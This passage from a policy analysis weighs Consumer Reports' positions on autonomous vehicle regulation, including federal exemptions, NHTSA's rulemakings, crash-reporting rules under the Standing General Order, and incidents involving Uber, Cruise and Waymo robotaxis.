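Injuries per mile are a reasonable measure of overall safety for a large fleet with years of data. Supporters of exemptions could point to this measure, but a vehicle that needs an exemption to enter service usually has no such record.

CR's alternative is still the rule Wallace proposed in 2017, which would exempt only driving equipment that automation can fully replace. CR told the Senate committee that companies should also have to supply safety evidence through a process NHTSA has publicly defined. H.R. 7390 comes close to CR's rule on which equipment to exempt. It would stop federal standards from requiring manual controls, or equipment intended only to support a human driver, in vehicles that only an ADS drives. These vehicles would have to give passengers a way to order a safe stop and get out. But the waiver would have no numerical cap, and companies would not have to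 apply for it.

### The case for moving faster

Some of the industry's arguments have little to do with safety. Gary Shapiro of the Consumer Technology Association warned that Congress must act to keep America the global leader in mobility, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*. A much better argument is that delay would lead to more deaths. In a 2017 modeling study, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared a policy that allows AVs once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all their scenarios, the early policy saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades.

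This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection, but CR does not demand that. The model also assumes that the cars are known to be 10% safer, and finding that out takes the kind of evidence CR wants companies to provide.

Waymo has the best evidence of safety so far. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared Waymo's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, through January 2025, with benchmarks for human drivers in the same areas and on the same types of road. They found 96% fewer injury-causing crashes between vehicles at intersections and 92% fewer injury-causing crashes with pedestrians. Crashes with serious injuries were also significantly rarer, and none of the 11 crash types studied was significantly more common. The researchers work for Waymo, but outsiders can check much of their work because the crash data come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

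These results resolve much of CR's doubt about Waymo. They don't show that *all* AVs are safer, which CR warned against assuming, because other companies' cars have different sensors and software. At the US average of roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would also have had fewer than one fatal crash over that distance, so the study provides little evidence about deaths. Beating the human benchmark is an important achievement, but the benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it is a lower standard than matching a competent and careful driver.

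A low overall crash rate can also hide specific faults. Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). A test of how the cars behave in construction zones might have revealed this problem before launch.

### The rules NHTSA is writing

Much of NHTSA's recent work removes obstacles for cars without a human driver. In September 2025, the Transportation Department announced three rulemakings to adapt standards on gear selection, windshields and lighting. In its comments on the windshield proposal, CR argued for keeping visibility requirements. In June 2026, the department proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for vehicles built exclusively for autonomous driving (Popa, 2026, *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement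 for autonomous vehicles*). The change would help Tesla, which plans to deploy its Cybercab without traditional controls.

In a Bloomberg interview that Claims Journal republished, Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said that the brake rule would keep existing performance requirements and remove only the parts that restrict design. He also saw no need for mirrors in a car that no human will ever drive. CR made the same point about mirrors in 2017, so the two sides are closer here than their rhetoric suggests. CR's Senate letter overstated its case when it said that federal standards contain performance requirements and "not design mandates," because the standards include a brake pedal requirement that NHTSA would have to remove.

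In July 2026 Morrison announced plans for rules on how AVs behave on the road. NHTSA will first ask the public and industry to help identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. Morrison wants objective standards, so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. The plan is very close to what CR asked for in February, but the rules alone would not provide the independent checks CR wants, since a manufacturer could presumably still certify its own results.

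Meanwhile, NHTSA has to enforce its existing standards. By September it was investigating Tesla's deployment of Cybercabs in Austin, according to a Techdirt post that is openly hostile to Elon Musk. The post quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, who thinks the investigation probably reflects frustration that Tesla, unlike Zoox, did not seek an exemption.

Officials aim to finish the behavior rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but they had not proposed any when Morrison spoke. The brake-pedal rule was already at the proposal stage, so companies may be free to remove the controls well before NHTSA has defined how well the car must drive. CR wants the standards to come first.

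## Crash reports, data access and responses to incidents

Once automated cars are on the road, NHTSA depends on companies to report their crashes. Its 2021 Standing General Order (SGO) requires companies to report certain crashes involving an automated driving system (ADS) or a Level 2 system. CR has defended the order since a presidential transition team reportedly proposed scrapping it, but the group also thinks too many crashes go unreported.

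### Who has to report what

The SGO applies only to companies that NHTSA lists in it, including carmakers such as Ford, the truck developer Aurora and the chipmaker Nvidia. Car owners and independent dealers don't have to report crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it began, even if the system turned off or a person took over just before the impact.

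| Result of the crash | ADS (Levels 3 to 5) | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital transport, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Report within 5 days of notice | Report within 5 days of notice |
| Vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within 5 days of notice | No report since June 16, 2025 |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
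| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | Monthly report if the ADS car crashed alone or struck another vehicle or object | No report |

An injury or airbag deployment in any vehicle involved in the crash counts toward the reporting criteria. A company that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

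NHTSA publishes the reports every month as data files. Anyone can look up the company, the model, the month, the type of road, what the car hit and, unless the company claims confidentiality, a written account of the crash. But *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA's guide to the data, warns against comparing companies by their crash totals, because companies don't have to report how many cars they run or how far the cars drive.

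Suppose company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 10, but A's cars drove 20 million miles and B's drove 2 million. A had 2 crashes per million miles and B had 5, so B had the worse record despite reporting fewer crashes. Mileage data makes a fair comparison possible, as in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), which gives 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

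### Keeping the order, and narrowing it

In January 2025, after Reuters reported the transition team's proposal, Consumer Reports urged the incoming administration to keep and improve the SGO. Lohr called it "an important tool for understanding and improving the safety of new driving technologies." CR also said many companies had "drastically underreported" crashes but gave no figures.

The Transportation Department kept the crash reporting order in April 2025 but narrowed it. In Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025), Lohr called the new version "a major missed opportunity" because it did nothing about underreporting. CR's main example was the change for Level 2 cars that need a tow.

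A driver using a Level 2 system might hit a guardrail and need a tow, though no airbag deploys, nobody goes to the hospital and the car hits no pedestrian. Before June 16, 2025, Ford or any other listed manufacturer that learned of such a crash had to report it. Manufacturers no longer have to, but a robotaxi operator must still report the same kind of crash within five days.

Much of the reason for collecting the data is to detect faults before they kill anyone. A fault in lane-keeping, for instance, could first cause a series of broken wheels. That is a reason to include this example, although the fact that nobody was badly hurt is an argument for leaving it out.

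NHTSA argued that the changes would reduce unnecessary burdens on companies while preserving the safety benefits. Companies previously had to file a report every month even when they had nothing to report, and to update old reports at fixed intervals even without new information. Several companies, such as the carmaker and the supplier of the driving system, might also have to report the same crash. Ending these requirements loses little information. The $1,000 threshold is also reasonable, since it mainly excludes cases such as a human driver tapping a robotaxi's bumper. Lohr acknowledged the effort to streamline the program. The burden argument is weaker for the tow-away change, which removed information as well as paperwork.

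In May 2026 Consumer Reports supported NHTSA's proposal to extend the data collection for three more years. Consumer Reports cited its January survey and asked the agency to fix two weaknesses.

### Crashes the manufacturer never hears about

A company's duty to report begins when it receives "notice" of a crash. NHTSA defines the term broadly, so a news story, a customer complaint or a lawsuit counts even if the company hasn't verified it. But the definition doesn't require a company to look for crashes.

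CR's best evidence that this matters is two fatal crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. In both, a Ford traveling at highway speed at night hit a stationary vehicle, and NTSB (2026) found that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before the crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. The five-day reporting deadline runs from when a company receives notice of a crash, so a report filed weeks after a death can still be on time.

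Ford's programs collected data from its cars wirelessly, but only to evaluate its system. According to the NTSB, they did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. In a reply published by ArcaMax, Ford stressed that the investigation had found no defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise and that alcohol was a key factor. The reply doesn't explain why Ford took so long to learn of the crashes, though it may be a good answer about what caused them.

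CR wants NHTSA to make clear that a manufacturer that can receive data from its cars or monitor their performance must also identify and report crashes. The NTSB recommended going further by requiring new Level 2 cars to notify the manufacturer automatically of any crash that the SGO covers. The NTSB's version seems better because a company could reduce its duties under CR's rule by collecting less data, whereas an equipment requirement would treat all manufacturers alike. It wouldn't cover the millions of Level 2 cars already on the road, though, so CR's proposal would still be useful for those with a data connection.

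The current system also makes careful companies look worse. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer with good data links may report more crashes than a rival simply because it knows about more of them. Underreporting can therefore result from ignorance as well as concealment, and the BlueCruise case is evidence of ignorance.

### What companies can keep confidential

CR also objects that companies can keep parts of their crash reports from the public. A company may claim confidentiality for three items: the automation system's version, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the crash narrative. NHTSA still receives all three, so the redactions hurt outside researchers and the public more than the regulator.

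Withholding information from the public can make crash reports much less useful. Without the software version, outsiders can't tell whether an update made crashes more common. If the report doesn't show whether the car was operating within the conditions its system was designed for, readers can't tell whether the system failed in those conditions or was being used where it shouldn't have been. The narrative often matters most, because the other fields may show only that a car hit a cyclist at an intersection, not who had the right of way.

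The argument for confidentiality is that these items can reveal trade secrets. A narrative might describe how the software classified an object, and a competitor could learn from it. NHTSA asks companies to redact only the specific words that qualify and to submit a justification, but it keeps the material confidential until its chief counsel decides. CR accepts that some technical details deserve protection but wants a "heavy presumption of transparency" for the details of a crash on a public road. This seems a fair compromise, since witnesses and police officers can often describe such a crash.

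### Two proposals to put reporting into law

The data repository in the SELF DRIVE Act would make crash reporting a statutory requirement. In January 2026, Consumer Reports objected that the bill appeared to give companies more room to claim confidentiality and that its reporting rules were weaker than the SGO's. If a robotaxi killed someone on June 1 and the company learned of it that day, the report would be due by June 6 under the SGO and by July 1 under the bill as introduced.

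CR preferred the goals of Representative Mullin's AV Safety Data Act, which would write the SGO's requirements into law for both Level 2 cars and AVs. The bill would also require monthly reports on miles traveled, unplanned stoppages, and crashes that injure vulnerable road users or people in other vehicles. Mileage data would make it possible to calculate every company's crash rate, and stoppage reports would cover incidents in which a robotaxi blocks a fire engine without touching it.

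But CR warned that the bill would also lock in the narrower rules of 2025, including the gap for Level 2 tow-away crashes, which is a real drawback. Still, a statute is harder to undo than an order, because an administration can withdraw an order by itself but only Congress can repeal a statute. CR had to campaign to save the SGO in 2025, so a permanent but imperfect law might be worth accepting, at least if NHTSA could still ask for more.

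CR also wants data "specific and detailed enough to allow for meaningful analysis," which arguably means data on more than crashes and stoppages. Near-misses, hard braking, disengagements (when the software or a person ends automated driving) and requests for remote assistance could reveal problems before anyone gets hurt. Counts of these events are harder to interpret and would need context, much as crash counts need mileage. Hard braking may be the right response to a child running into the road, and a company whose cars request remote help whenever their software is uncertain would report more requests than a less cautious rival.

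### Uber and Waymo in Arizona, 2018

CR pressed harder for evidence before deployment after two crashes in Arizona. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe killed a pedestrian, the first person known to have died in an AV crash. Uber had reportedly concluded that the car's sensors detected her but its software classified her as a harmless object, such as a plastic bag. In Consumers Union's *Uber, Waymo Crashes Raise Safety, Transparency Concerns with Self-Driving Cars* (2018), Friedman said that if the report was correct, the software "was not ready for public roads."

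The second crash, in Chandler on May 4, is weaker evidence against automation. A Honda swerved across the median and struck a Waymo test vehicle, which Waymo said a person was driving. Friedman conceded that a conventional car might not have avoided the crash either. He asked whether the person had just taken over from the software, and whether the software would have recognized the threat. The SGO's 30-second window now addresses the first question, but companies still don't have to report what their software would have done.

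CR concluded from both crashes that companies should not test on public roads, let alone sell rides, until they have proven their systems safe, and that they should publish detailed records of their closed-track tests and simulations. Taken literally, the first demand is too strict, because some of the evidence about how a system handles real streets can only come from testing there. Publishing the records is easier to justify, since it would let outsiders judge whether a car is ready for supervised testing. Supervision alone is not enough, since the Uber car in the Tempe crash had a backup driver. After investigating that crash, the NTSB called for developers, operators, and state and federal agencies to help make such tests safe, as NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021) recounts.

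### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but still hit the pedestrian. It then tried to pull over and dragged the person about 20 feet, according to Fortune (2023).

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists grounds that include unsafe vehicles and misrepresentation of safety information. In the suspension order, which KQED obtained, the department wrote that Cruise had "failed to disclose that the AV executed a pullover maneuver."

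Cruise then recalled the collision detection software in 950 driverless systems, according to its *Equipment Recall Report*, dated November 2, 2023. The company estimated that without the update, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a hypothetical fleet driving 50 million miles a year would have between one such crash every two years and five every year.

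CR appears to have made no public statement about the Cruise crash, but the case supports two of its positions. The first is that regulators need access to the underlying data, because a company's summary can leave out crucial facts. The second is that state permits can provide a fast remedy. California took the driverless cars off its roads nine days before Cruise filed its federal recall. NHTSA had already opened an investigation by then, but the federal response was slower.

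### Waymo's school buses and recalls

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release in August 2025 changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The software could then determine that a car stopped for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo traced the first known case to September 22 and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault. It updated all affected cars by November 17 and filed a recall covering 3,067 systems in December. No collisions had occurred.

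For that reason, the SGO did not apply. NHTSA opened its investigation in October in response to a media report (Michigan Public, 2025). The agency can act on any information about a defect, but here it depended on someone noticing the problem and a journalist reporting it. The case is also a good reason to review software updates, since earlier versions did not have the fault.

After the recall, the school district in Austin reported further incidents on January 12 and 14, 2026, according to the NTSB, which is investigating them. These incidents may have a different cause from the one Waymo fixed.

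That same month, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo said its car hit the child at a significantly lower speed than the roughly 14 mph its model predicted for a fully attentive human driver (Education Week (2026)). The comparison is relevant, but a careful driver might have approached the school more slowly. NHTSA said it would examine how Waymo's cars behave around schools at drop-off and pickup times, including whether they obey speed limits.

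Three more recalls followed in 2026:

- In May, Waymo recalled 3,791 systems because its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road. An empty car had driven into floodwater on April 20. Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive that same day, but was still developing a final fix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).
- In June, it recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 had driven into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026)). Some had passed signs announcing that the ramp was closed, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported.
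- In November, it recalled 4,488 robotaxis after 11 entries into closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final fix and kept its cars off freeways, according to Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*.

The recall numbers are large because one software fault can affect nearly the whole fleet, but Waymo was also able to restrict every car on the day of the flood incident. Recalls worked fairly well for containing known faults but less well for finding them. The repeated problem with closed freeway lanes suggests that filing a recall doesn't always fix the fault.

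CR appears to have issued no statement on the Santa Monica crash or on any of these recalls.

### Robotaxis at emergency scenes

Many complaints about robotaxis don't involve a crash. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarizes a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, even though Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks that human drivers pose.

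On July 8, 2026, Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases." NHTSA (2026) called developers to meetings by the end of the month and said it would keep using its enforcement powers against those that did not address significant safety concerns. Yet NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* promoted the letter alongside the agency's efforts to cut red tape for the industry.

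Morrison did not name any company in the letter or say how many incidents there had been. Monthly stoppage reports like those CR had supported in January would show which fleets block emergency crews most often and whether those fleets improve. CR appears not to have commented on the letter.

Mullin's emergency response bill, introduced later that month, would deal with the problem more directly by requiring a 24-hour hotline between companies and emergency crews and letting officials digitally block AVs from an emergency zone. Waymo supports the bill and already follows many of the practices in it, according to ABC7 San Francisco.
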